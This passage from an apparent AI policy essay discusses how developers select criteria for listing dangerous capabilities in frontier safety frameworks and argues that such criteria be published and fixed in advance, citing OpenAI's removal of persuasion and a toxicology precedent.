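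Nuclear weapons and manipulation therefore both get provisional entries, for different reasons. Biological weapons, graded Probable, get a full entry. A general ability such as clear writing gets no entry because it has no specific threat model.

### Could someone choose the criteria to get the list they want?

A developer could easily write criteria that produce the list it wants. To exclude manipulation, it could require harm to be immediate or count only deaths. To include it, it could add "effects on society" and leave the phrase undefined. OpenAI published its five criteria and removed persuasion in the same document, so outsiders cannot tell whether the criteria led to the decision or the decision influenced the criteria. Outside checks are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI approves its threat models internally, without third-party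 validation.

A developer should therefore fix and publish its criteria before it judges any entry. It could invite comments for 90 days, then leave the criteria unchanged for at least a year. When the criteria took effect, it would apply them to every existing entry and publish each result. If it later changed a criterion, it would publish the result for every entry under both the old and new versions, so anyone could see which capabilities the change had added to the list or removed from it.

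The US National Toxicology Program did roughly this when it revised its general criteria before reviewing saccharin. People still disagreed about the result, but they could argue about whether saccharin met criteria that were already public.

The people who write the criteria usually know which entries are in dispute, so publishing the criteria first does not make them impartial. The table proposed here has the same weakness, because the arguments over persuasion and nuclear weapons came before it. A developer that wants to adopt the table should first have outsiders choose several capabilities that played no part in its design, and test it on those.
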